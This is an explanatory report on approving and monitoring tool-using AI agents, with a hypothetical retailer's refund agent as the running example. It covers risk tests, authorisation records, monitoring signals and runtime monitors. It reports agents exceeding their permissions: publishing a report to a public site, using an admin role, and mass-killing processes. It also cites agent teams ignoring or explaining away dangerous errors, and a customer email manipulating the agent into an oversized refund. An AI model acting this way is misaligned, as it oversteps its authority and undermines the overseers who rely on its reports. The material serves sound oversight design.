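When a risk's rating determines who can accept it, a team that wants a quick signature from a nearby official has a reason to argue for "moderate", and the matrices behind such ratings leave plenty of room for argument. The person waiting for the approval should therefore not set the rating.

### Three tests of acceptable risk

The committee tested the refund agent against a fixed limit, which is the easiest test to apply and to audit. However, a limit depends on someone choosing a sensible number, and it gives the team no reason to improve an agent that already passes. Suppose two of the five test errors were second refunds for the same order. A simple check for duplicates would take a day to program and would cut the expected loss from £200 to £120 a week. The limit does not require this check, because £200 is already under £500.

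A second test requires the check. British health and safety law obliges employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a safeguard only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Spending a day on programming to save £80 a week is far from grossly disproportionate.

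Harder cases depend on what "grossly" means. If staff spent one minute approving each refund, the retailer would pay £500 a week to prevent at most £200 in losses. The cost is at least two and a half times the benefit, which is disproportionate but perhaps not grossly so. If live data showed that 4% of refunds were wrong, the loss would be £1,600 a week and staff approval would easily pay for itself. A team that uses this test therefore has to repeat it as evidence comes in.

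The third test is whether the benefits outweigh the risk. According to *The ATO Bottleneck* (Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026), written by two former defence officials, a US authorising official signs an authorisation to operate (ATO) only after understanding the remaining vulnerabilities and concluding that the benefit to the mission outweighs the risk. This test suits a military system whose absence could lead to deaths, because a fixed limit on risk doesn't account for the consequences of not having the system.

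The benefit test is much too generous for the refund agent, which saves the retailer £1,500 a week. If the matching software leaked several hundred customers' details every year, at £52,000 a leak, the average cost would be £1,000 a week. Wrong refunds add £200, so the agent would still pass the test, with a net saving of £300 a week. Few people would call a yearly leak acceptable, least of all the customers, who would suffer much of the harm and get little of the saving.

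The tests also disagree about the two changes that raised the agent's rating to high. Suppose that removing the £50 cap saves another £300 a week in staff time:

| Version of the agent | Fixed limit | ALARP | Benefits outweigh risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Passes: £200 a week, medium risk | Fails until the team adds the duplicate check | Passes: £1,500 against £200, plus rare leaks |
| Without the £50 cap | Fails: £700 a week, high risk | Fails: restoring the cap costs £300 and saves £500 | Passes: £1,800 against £700, plus rare leaks |
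| With the email tool and all orders | Fails: high risk of disclosure | Fails if a narrower tool would do the job | Unclear: nobody knows how likely a mass leak is |

The version without the cap passes the benefit test even though the retailer would be £200 a week better off with the cap, because the test on its own compares the agent only with having no agent, not with safer versions. A reviewer can avoid this by applying all three tests in order, first refusing any agent above the risk limit, then requiring every reasonable safeguard, and finally asking whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines the first two tests in a similar way, with an upper limit on risk and a duty to further reduce risks that fall below it.

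The European Union's AI Act is less specific. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable" after risk management measures are taken, but it gives no number and does not say what makes a risk acceptable. It also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which on its face is stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost. A provider who only compared benefits with risks would have trouble showing that it had met this second requirement.

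Article 9(5) covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Refunds are not on the list, so the retailer's agent would fall outside the article even if the retailer sold in the EU. The classification depends on the system's use, and the organisation's own risk rating does not affect it. An agent that ranks job applicants could be rated medium risk on a company's matrix and still have to meet Article 9(5).

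### Committees, single signatories and delay

The refund case shows the main advantage of a committee. Security found the merged accounts, legal asked about wrongful refusals, and the risk analyst saw that little could be concluded from five errors. A single reviewer would have needed all of that knowledge.

A committee can also make it unclear who is responsible. Legal may vote yes on the assumption that security has tested the software thoroughly, while security assumes that legal would object if a leak mattered. If the agent fails, each member can point to the others' votes. Committees are slow, too. A case that just misses a monthly meeting waits four weeks, and this retailer would lose £6,000 in savings. But the extra week for the merged accounts cost £1,500 and may have prevented a £52,000 leak.

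Relying on a single signatory does not appear to have made authorisation fast in the United States. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the process slow, duplicative and ineffective after more than a decade of reform. It quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were "sitting on the shelf" waiting for authorisation. Carroll attributes much of the trouble to the system around the official: separate legal authorities, competing incentives, and little public information about who can approve what. Contractors also often assume that an earlier approval of the same software is enough, but a new mission with different staff and procedures needs a new approval.

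*Stewards of Mission Risk* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026) rejects the common picture of the authorising official as a roadblock. Letteer and Sienkiewicz likewise blame manual evidence gathering, incomplete vendor documents and layers of review beneath the official. They add that officials fear auditors and respond with more paperwork.

It is unclear how slow the process is. Carroll searched public and internal government sources for baseline data on the whole process or its individual stages, found none, and relied on documents and practitioners' accounts instead. Letteer and Sienkiewicz estimate that automation could shorten the cycle by 40% to 60%, but they provide no supporting data and recommend a specific vendor's product. This evidence does not show whether committees or single signatories are slower.

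Carroll proposes five remedies:

- Publish which security controls are critical and what each authorising official may approve.
- Put the paperwork into standard, machine-readable formats, with AI to help fill in the forms.
- Once a system meets the critical controls, stop working through the rest as a checklist and have AI systems attack it continuously to find weaknesses.
- Experiment with AI agents that retrieve existing assessments so that other reviewers can reuse them.
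- Presume that a system in certain defined classes is adequate across the military once one official has authorised it, except for listed high-risk missions, and reward contractors for fixing security problems.

She acknowledges that these carry risks of their own. A central store of everyone's vulnerabilities would be a target for attackers, and reviewers may come to trust the AI's findings too readily. She would introduce the retrieval agents only after a trial on low-impact, unclassified systems had shown them to be accurate and secure, and would permanently keep them away from nuclear command systems. She also rejects an earlier proposal to skip assessment before authorisation, because a financial penalty cannot undo a leak of sensitive data.

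The first three remedies would suit AI agents well, especially continuous attack testing, because an agent may behave differently from one run to the next. The presumption of adequacy is riskier because much of an agent's risk comes from the tools and data that each organisation connects to it, as with the refund agent's email tool. A second retailer could reuse the first one's test results, but it would still need to examine its own connections.

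For most agents of low to medium risk, a committee or a few specialists should probably challenge the case, and one named person should decide by a set date. That person may overrule an objection but must answer it in writing. This keeps most of the committee's knowledge and makes clear who accepted the risk. Simple cases can also skip the meeting if the specialists can send their comments separately.

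### Activities that nobody can list

All of these arrangements assume that the reviewers know what they are approving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, challenges that assumption. In a conventional assessment, the assessor works from a list of activities, rates each one, checks its safeguards and signs for the list. An AI agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again, and it may change its strategy along the way. Many of its activities are determined only while it runs, so a list drawn up beforehand will be incomplete. An assessor cannot rate an activity that is missing from the list, and a careful assessor will not sign for it.

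The usual reply is to narrow the action-space until the list is complete, but this can remove the reason for having an agent. If the retailer's agent could only follow a fixed script for three kinds of complaint, ordinary software might do the job more cheaply.

The argument is strong against lists of activities but weaker against limits on effects. Nobody can list every complaint that customers might send, or every chain of reasoning the refund agent might follow. But each chain can end only in a refund of at most £50 to the card used for the order, a refusal, or a short notice to the customer. An assessor can rate those outcomes without knowing how the agent will reach them. The agent can still interpret vague complaints, which is where it saves the most time.

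This works only while the list of effects is short. Even a single general email tool can send anything the agent knows to anyone, so the assessor again faces activities that nobody can list. The retailer can restrict the tool to a form that contains a parcel number and goes only to the couriers' addresses. The agent can still find lost parcels, and the assessor can describe the worst that a message could do. No such form exists for an agent that has to browse the web and write to whomever it finds useful. Its reviewers have to confine it to systems where any damage would be tolerable, require human approval for its messages, or refuse it.

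The remedy is weaker still when other organisations' agents are involved. Gradient Institute distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If a courier uses its own agent to answer the retailer's messages, the retailer can still restrict what its own agent sends and which replies it may act on. The retailer cannot restrict the courier's agent, so the operations director can accept the risk of acting on a false reply but cannot guarantee that the courier's agent won't send one.

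## What an approval with monitoring contains

When the retailer's operations director accepts the refund agent's residual risk, he has to write down what he is approving and on what conditions. Staff who read only that the agent "may operate subject to monitoring" would not know which version of the agent he meant, what to check or when to stop it. The closest formal model for a fuller document is the US government's authorisation to operate (ATO).

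### The authorisation to operate

Under NIST's framework for government systems, the system's owner first assembles a package of evidence. It contains an executive summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports on whether the safeguards work, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and how the owner intends to correct them. The authorising official then issues a decision that sets out terms and conditions, a termination date, and any events that would trigger a review.

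The terms and conditions are restrictions that the owner must follow. For example, if an agency needs to test a system in live use before all its safeguards are ready, the official can limit the number of users, restrict the hours of use, require extra logging and switch off functions that the test doesn't need. The official can move the termination date earlier if concerns grow, and can rescind the authorisation if the owner breaks its terms. NIST mentions failure to maintain effective monitoring as a possible reason to rescind it.

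An agency can also replace the termination date with ongoing authorisation, in which the official regularly reviews monitoring data and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. The system must already have passed a complete initial review, and the agency must have a monitoring programme that checks safeguards as rigorously and as often as its strategy requires. NIST suggests starting with low-impact systems, where organisations can usually tolerate more risk. It also warns that ongoing authorisation is impractical unless software does a substantial part of the monitoring.

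The US Defense Department asks more of teams that want continuous authorisation. Its February 2022 memorandum requires them to demonstrate, among other things, a "complete understanding of activities" inside the system's boundary and an ability to respond to cyber threats in real time (DoD, 2022). Few teams could honestly claim to completely understand an AI agent's activities, since the agent chooses many of them while it runs. Authorisation for a new agent should therefore start with a termination date, and the agent's owner can argue for ongoing authorisation once there is a record of live use.

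The department also has an "ATO with conditions", which sounds like approval with monitoring but was developed for riskier systems. The department's July 2022 instruction (DoD, 2022) lists it alongside the ordinary ATO, interim authorisation to test, and denial, but the definitions are on a departmental website. Under the previous version (DoD, 2014), it was for systems that a critical mission needed despite high or very high risks that nobody could fix immediately. A chief information officer had to give permission, and the authorising official had to review the system within six months. A retailer can copy the conditions and the short review period for a refund agent, but it has no critical mission that would justify running a high-risk one.

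### The parts of the record

A sound record starts with the agent's purpose and users. The refund agent's error rate was measured on 1,000 requests from ordinary shoppers. If the record omits this, the sales team may give trade customers the same email address, and the agent will start judging refund requests for 40-item orders, which nobody tested it on.

The record also lists the agent's tools and the credentials it uses for them. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to an accountable person, with narrow and time-limited permissions. The refund agent still logs in with the account made for call-centre staff, so nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or a clerk opened an order, and disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock out the call centre.

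The retailer buys its model from a supplier, which may replace it with a newer one. The record needs to name the model version, or people will keep quoting old test results for a model that no longer runs. The agent's written instructions need version numbers for the same reason. PwC Singapore, which uses three coordinated agents to draft reports, makes its development team responsible for noticing model changes and managing updates.

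For each limit, the record should give the figure and the system that enforces it. Otherwise an engineer who moves the retailer to a new payment system may mistake the £50 cap for an old default and leave it out.

Monitoring signals need thresholds and review dates. Without a threshold, staff have to argue each week about whether there are too many errors, and those who like the agent will find reasons to say there aren't. If no review date is set, the retailer may collect months of data that nobody reads.

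The risk owner should be a named person, and any successor should have to accept the risk themselves. If the head of customer service leaves and nobody formally takes over, alerts may keep going to her closed mailbox. NIST has a similar rule for authorising officials. A new official who finds the risk acceptable signs a new or updated decision. One who does not can start a new authorisation or set new terms, but the new terms do not extend the original termination date.

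Someone must also be able to stop the agent at any hour, and this is often a different person. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) treats interruptibility as a separate principle from human oversight. If only the head of customer service can stop the refund agent, a fault on Saturday night could use up the week's 2,000 refunds, worth up to £100,000, before she logs in on Monday.

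Finally, the record lists the changes that require a new decision. IMDA's examples include model updates, new business contexts, worsening performance and changes in regulation. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as prompt refinements and a full review for model updates or changes in autonomy. However, a small edit to a prompt can have a large effect. Changing "refund if the item arrived damaged" to "refund if the customer says the item arrived damaged" could cost the retailer a lot of money. NIST's test is better here because it counts a change as significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. The retailer can apply the same test to changes that affect its financial losses.

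Dropping a safeguard should also require a new decision. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects this vetting to become unnecessary as the agent improves. It may be right, but someone should have to decide that from evidence before the vetting stops.

### A record for the refund agent

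The retailer's record fits on a page:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Approved with monitoring, 11 January 2027 |
| **Purpose** | Decide refund requests that arrive by email and notify the customer |
| **Users** | Retail customers whose email matches one account that clerks have never merged |
| **Tools and credentials** | Look up the matched account's orders, request a refund, send a notice to the account's address; the agent's own login |
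| **Versions** | Model version as tested; instructions version 7; matching software version 3 |
| **Limits** | £50 a refund, original card only, 2,000 refunds a week; the payment system enforces all three |
| **Accepted risk** | Wrong refunds: £200 a week expected, £465 on the pessimistic estimate, £500 at most. Disclosure of customer data: medium |
| **Signals and thresholds** | Staff recheck 200 random refunds and 50 random refusals a week. Three wrong refunds: risk owner investigates by the next working day. Two wrong refusals: same response. One notice with another customer's details: stop the agent immediately |
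| **Review dates** | First Monday of each month, from 1 February |
| **Risk owner** | Head of customer service |
| **Able to stop the agent** | Duty operations manager, at any hour, by disabling the agent's login |
| **Expiry** | 30 June 2027; the login expires the same day |
| **Re-approval triggers** | New model version, tool, data source or group of users; change to refund policy or to any limit; new risk owner; any risk above medium |
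| **Accepted by** | Operations director, with the security lead's dissent attached |

The threshold of three wrong refunds follows from the retailer's tolerance limit of £500. Staff recheck a tenth of the refunds, so each error they find stands for about ten. If they find three, there were probably about 30 wrong refunds that week, which at £20 each comes to £600 and exceeds the limit. The 250 weekly rechecks take four minutes each, or nearly 17 hours in total, and cost £250, which reduces the agent's weekly saving from £1,500 to £1,250.

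Some conditions must be met once, before launch. The team must replace the call-centre login, install the check for duplicate refunds, repeat the test on merged accounts with no wrong matches, and add a staff contact to every refusal. The duty manager must also have stopped the agent in a drill. Someone independent of the team should confirm each item before the agent starts.

Other conditions have to hold for as long as the agent runs. The payment system must keep enforcing the limits, logging must continue, staff must recheck the weekly sample, and a duty manager must be available. A launch checklist can confirm that logging is enabled, but logging could fail two months later, so the retailer needs to check these conditions repeatedly.

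The retailer can keep a plan of action and milestones for improvements that can wait until after launch. For example, it might plan to separate the merged accounts by 31 March so that the agent can serve those customers too, with staff handling their emails until then. Any improvement the director needs to bring the risk within tolerance should be a condition for launch.

### How a temporary approval becomes permanent

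Suppose the retailer's record had no expiry date. By September the supplier has replaced the model twice, the clerk who rechecked refunds has changed jobs, and the operations director has left the company. Each change should have led to a review, but nobody was responsible for starting one. The agent keeps paying refunds because stopping it would take effort. Nobody has been looking for incidents, yet staff may cite the months without a known one as proof that the agent is safe.

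An approval with an expiry date ends unless someone with authority renews it. If nobody has renewed it by 30 June, the agent's login stops working and staff take over refunds again. The login itself has to expire because a date in a document would not stop the agent. The head of customer service would lose the savings from using the agent if the approval lapsed, so she has a reason to get the evidence ready in time. By 30 June, staff will have rechecked about 4,800 refunds, nearly five times as many as in the original test.

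Stopping the agent suddenly can also do harm. Staff would need about 133 more hours a week to process refunds, and customers might wait longer for their money. The retailer should therefore start the renewal review several weeks early and plan who would take over the work. Renewals without a real review are harder to prevent. If the director extends the approval at the end of a long meeting without looking at the data, the expiry date has only delayed the neglect by six months. Still, his signature shows who made that choice, which would be unclear if the approval had continued by default.

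### Dayos, GovTech and CodeBuddy

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026, describes several working arrangements that show how much depends on the wording of conditions.

An approval record based on Dayos's three tiers of help-desk tickets would leave important questions open. In the automated tier, only the employee who asked for help has to confirm the agent's solution. Dayos puts "access requests" in this tier and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, but giving someone access usually means changing their permissions. The agent also classifies incoming tickets itself, so it could mistake a sensitive request for an automated one and carry it out, unless its login lacks the necessary permissions. The audit interval, "biweekly", is also ambiguous, since it can mean twice a week or every two weeks. If it means every two weeks, someone wrongly given access could keep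 it for 14 days before an audit, and for longer if the sample missed their ticket. A record that gave the interval in days and the number of tickets to audit would be easier to enforce.

GovTech controlled risk mainly by keeping the first phase of its coding-agent rollout small. Before that release, it tested for common failures and attacks, including manipulation of the agents and compromised tool servers. It added a third agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. In the second phase, developers in other agencies will get the coding agents, while GovTech's own developers will be the first to try approved connections to outside tools, beginning with the design program Figma. GovTech will therefore mostly introduce new users and new tools separately, which should make it easier to trace a problem to its cause.

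The first phase also led GovTech to loosen a condition. Developers were tiring of constant approval requests, so GovTech let them opt for a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run some commands without asking. This was probably sensible, since tired people approve carelessly, but it gave the agents more autonomy, which would trigger re-approval under most records.

IMDA's account of the rollout gives launch dates but no result that would have ended the first phase early. The *Reference Operating Model* from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office attaches questions to each stage. A pilot has to show whether the idea is worth pursuing and whether the team can identify the risk. A "managed beta" tests whether the system is safe with limited users under controlled conditions, and a "beta" tests whether it is safe with real users and data. A system goes live once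 it is safe, reliable and "continuously assured at scale". The team still has to decide what evidence would answer each question.

Developers using Tencent's CodeBuddy give much smaller approvals as they work, but these can also outlast their purpose. A developer might grant lasting permission for a shell command in January, when the project is a harmless prototype, and that permission could still apply in June, when the project contains customers' passwords. Tencent advises stricter settings for projects with sensitive data, but someone has to notice that the project now needs them.

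CodeBuddy's check for suspicious commands works like a re-approval trigger, but only if the software detects the danger. An expiry date would work even if the software detected nothing. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language, which helps people who cannot read them. But the explanations appear to come from the agent, so an agent that misunderstood its task could describe a harmful command as harmless.

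### Naming a safety lead in a team of agents

Approving several agents individually does not amount to approving them as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible on the data provided. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software from a team of one manager and eight coders than for software from a single agent.

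On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower on safety than the single agent. A reviewer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from the same team's results on other tasks.

Much of the problem on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors. When they did find one, they often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on this task, but explained the news results less clearly.

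The most reliable remedy combined a shared safety document with a safety lead, a coder with authority to fix problems anywhere in the project. Even with both, teams running on Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below the single agent on the news task. In the sepsis task, the lead alone worked well on three of the five models and unevenly on the other two. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did mutual review or a rule to report concerns to the manager.

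An approval record for a team should name its safety lead and include the safety document. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments the lead was itself an AI agent, so the record should name a human risk owner too. The lead can also change any file, which gives it one of the largest action spaces in the team, so it needs its own limits. The researchers tested only Claude models, on software and consulting tasks, so a company whose agents make payments should run its own comparison.

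### What the law requires

Legal duties to monitor AI mostly concern systems of higher risk than the ones discussed here. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and to use it to check that the systems still comply with the Act. Providers must write a plan for this monitoring and include it in the system's technical documentation. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

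The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus" amendments, which the EU negotiated in 2026, delay them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until then, the monitoring duty applies to little in practice.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, and then monitor them for poor performance and adverse effects, including those caused by changes in the system or its surroundings. They had a year to comply, and must stop using a system that does not meet the requirements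 unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum would probably cover an agent that decides who receives a welfare benefit, but not one that summarises internal meetings.

Neither text requires the retailer to monitor its refund agent. But data protection and consumer law still apply if the agent discloses customers' details or refuses them money they are owed.

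## Which signals to monitor in an agent that uses tools

The refund agent's approval record relies mainly on clerks who recheck 250 decisions a week. The clerks can find errors only in the decisions they pick, often days after the agent made them. The agent's software, the payment system and the customers also produce evidence, much of it within seconds, and the retailer has to choose what to collect.

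### One refund request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer writes that her £32 kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and the agent refunds her. A full record of the case would look like this:

| Layer | What the retailer can record |
|---|---|
| **Instruction** | The customer's email, version 7 of the agent's instructions, the model version |
| **Plan** | Find the order, check the date, refund the kettle |
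| **Tool call** | Request a refund on order 4471, amount £32, reason "damaged" |
| **Permission check** | Agent's own login, under £50, original card, no earlier refund on this order: allowed |
| **Result** | Payment system accepts the request and returns a reference number |
| **Change outside the agent** | £32 leaves the retailer's bank account |
| **Customer's reaction** | Silence, thanks or a complaint |

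The seven rows are spread across several systems. The first three are in the agent's software, the next two are in the payment system, and the last two are in the bank statement and the customer service inbox. Unless every system stores the same case number, somebody has to match the records by hand.

Some layers are also easier to record than others. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep an agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. Without a record of permissions, an investigator can see that the agent paid £32 but not whether the payment system was still enforcing the limits that day.

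### When the answer is right and the actions are wrong

The customer's notice reads "We have refunded £32 because your kettle arrived damaged." Suppose the agent copied the price from her email without opening her order. The refund and the notice are still correct, because she told the truth. The next customer writes that his £15 toaster cost £45, and the agent pays him £45. A clerk who read only the first notice would have found nothing wrong, but the log would have shown that the agent issued the first refund without looking up the order.

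This is why some researchers check the tool calls as well as the answer. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow procedures, gives an example of two runs that pass a check of the final answer. Its rules cover the order of the tool calls and the values in them. For the refund agent, such a rule would require a lookup before every refund and an amount that matches the price in the lookup.

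A log entry marked "completed" is also weak evidence of success, because it may only mean that the agent stopped. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, point out that a coding agent can finish building a program that is still full of bugs.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) argues that testers should judge an agent's whole sequence of actions in context. Of the 262 papers it classifies on validating such systems, 105 are mainly about behaviour and only 14 are mainly about whether a system stays acceptable over time. These counts don't measure quality, but anyone planning months of monitoring will find relatively little research to draw on.

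### Signals from the agent's actions

**Refused and out-of-scope calls** are actions that the agent attempted but a limit blocked, such as a £180 refund when the cap is £50. They are useful early evidence because the attempt did no damage. A sudden cluster may mean that someone is attacking the agent, or that a recent edit to its instructions deleted the sentence about the cap. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and for repeated failures to call a tool. This signal misses all harm within the limits, such as a wrong refund of £20. A month without refusals may mean that the limit has stopped working, so staff should occasionally test it with a request that ought to fail.

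**New tools, destinations and credentials** show that the range of actions open to the agent has grown, possibly before anyone has misused it. Software can detect them by comparing every call with the lists in the approval record. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two cases from the company's own use of its coding agent. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both. An agent with a fixed job should produce few such alerts, but one that researches topics on the web will produce many because it constantly visits new destinations. This signal also can't detect misuse of a tool already on the approved list.

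**Writes, deletions, payments and messages** cause most direct damage, so IMDA advises organisations to prioritise them. Counts and totals reveal sudden changes. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of running software. Together with deletions it had queued, this would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Stopping one process is routine, so the large number was the warning sign. Totals are poor at revealing small, steady errors, such as ten wrong £20 refunds among 2,000 correct ones.

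**Sensitive data leaving** is harder to measure because software has to examine content. The retailer can scan each notice for names, addresses and order numbers that do not belong to the customer's account. This would catch most crude attempts to extract a neighbour's address, perhaps on the first notice, but miss any address the agent had reworded. It would also miss the fault that worried the security lead. If a clerk once merged two people's accounts and nobody marked the merger, the scan would treat both people's orders as one customer's. Detecting that requires information from outside the matching software, such as the name on the payment card.

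**Repeated calls, loops and cost** show that an agent is stuck. Wang and colleagues describe agents that keep delegating a task to further agents until they reach a limit or run out of time. Counting calls per task reveals this within minutes, usually well before the supplier's bill would. But an agent that gives up too early makes few calls and looks efficient, so the retailer should check unusually short runs as well as long ones.

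### Complaints, reversals and human overrides

Complaints and reversed refunds come from outside the agent's own records, so they can reveal errors that all the software missed. For example, a customer who receives someone else's order details will notice even if the matching software failed to detect the mismatch. But complaints arrive late, and they mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because people rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed. The retailer therefore still needs the weekly recheck to find wrongful payments.

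Overrides are cases where a person rejects or changes what the agent did. IMDA recommends tracking how often they happen and how long reviewers take, because very few overrides or very quick decisions may mean that people are approving without reading. They may also mean that the agent is working well, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

Anthropic has published the most detailed usage data on this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, where it sees only single actions. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure is over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer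 users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rising interruption rate could therefore mean that the agent is making more mistakes or that users have become more attentive.

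Across the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These figures are a poor benchmark for a retailer because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, agents that make many calls counted more heavily, and Anthropic's own model classified the data. A company may also review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

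How often people approve depends heavily on what they are approving. By August 2026, Claude Code users were accepting 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the individual requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people were reading them. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered at least 50 requests.

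The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also had an automatic reviewer to promote, which replaces most of these requests. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue, so an approval rate means little without some test of whether the person approving is paying attention.

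The clerks who check the refund agent's work don't approve payments in advance, but the same problem affects their rechecks. They look at about 800 refunds a month, and the launch test suggests that two or three of those will be wrong with the duplicate check running. A clerk who finds none may have had none to find or may have stopped reading. The retailer can find out by slipping a few refunds it knows are wrong into the sample.

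### Changes to the agent and gaps in the log

A change in the model, instructions or tools can be a warning before the agent's behavior changes. The retailer can record the model version and a fingerprint of the instructions with every call, and compare both with the approval record. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if even one word does. This method misses changes the supplier makes to the model without changing its version name, as well as changes in the world, such as a new product that breaks more often than the old ones.

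Every other signal depends on working logs. A broken log produces no alerts, which on a dashboard looks the same as a week without problems. The retailer can have the agent's software send a test event to the log every few minutes and set an alarm for when one fails to arrive. It can also compare the log's totals with the payment system's at the end of each day. If the payment system made 290 refunds and the log contains 281, nine are missing. This comparison works because the two systems count separately, but it would not reveal refunds logged with the wrong reasons.

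IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. The agent should not have permission to edit its log, and people whose bonuses depend on the savings it produces probably shouldn't either.

### Ranking the signals for the refund agent

The retailer should give most attention to harm that its fixed limits do not already contain:

| Rank | Signal | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
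| 1 | Customer data in notices | The most serious risk, and no fixed limit controls the wording |
| 2 | Health of the logging | The approval lapses in substance if nobody can see the agent |
| 3 | Refunds paid | The main expected loss; totals and rechecks cover different errors |
| 4 | Changes in model, instructions or tools | One supplier update can make the test results obsolete |
| 5 | Complaints and reversals | The best chance of finding unmarked merged accounts and unlawful refusals |
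| 6 | Refused calls | The limits already hold, but attempts may reveal an attack |
| 7 | New tools, destinations or credentials | Rare here because software fixes the card and the address; one case is serious |
| 8 | Human overrides | Clerks review only a sample, so this mostly measures the clerks |
| 9 | Loops and cost | The task is short and the payment limits still apply |

A coding agent would need its signals in a different order. It can write to many files and reach many services, so new destinations and deletions would come first, and there might be no complaints to monitor.

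### Capturing attempts and effects with AgenticRV

The retailer must also decide where to capture each action. Software inside the agent can record which customer and task an action belongs to, but it may miss activity elsewhere. A checkpoint at the payment system can record every request that arrives there, but little about why the agent made it. Wang and colleagues found in their review of logging that most tools work from inside the agent, some work from outside, and only a few do both.

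*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, an architecture for combining monitors. (RV stands for runtime verification, which means checking a program against rules while it runs.) Small pieces of software called adapters sit inside the agent's workflow and at its connections to tools and to other agents. Each adapter converts what happens there into an event in a common format, with a source, a type, a time and, where available, a stage such as "before" or "completed". Each monitor receives only the parts of the event it needs and returns a verdict. A decision component combines the verdicts and sends the adapter a decision to allow or block the action.

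An adapter can either report an action or hold it until the monitors return their results. Only holding the action can prevent harm. An event labelled "before" gives no protection if the action proceeds without waiting for those results.

AgenticRV records attempts separately from the sequence of completed effects, so a rejected request still appears in the audit history. Suppose a customer uses an email to persuade the refund agent to request £400, and the payment system rejects the request. Logging it as a payment would make the weekly total wrong, but omitting it would leave the security lead unaware of the attempt.

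The distinction also affects what the agent may do next. The first request above £50 permanently violates the rule "no request above £50 ever occurs", even if the system blocks the payment. If the system blocks everything while any rule is in violation, the agent can never pay another customer. Ferrando's alternative is to check whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened so far. Resetting the monitor after each rejection could erase an approval, or the withdrawal of one, that later decisions depend on.

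Separate records also help when the outcome is unknown. If the connection drops just after the agent requests a £32 payment, the log contains an attempt with no result, but the payment may have gone through. The agent's software should check the payment system before trying again, or the customer may get £64.

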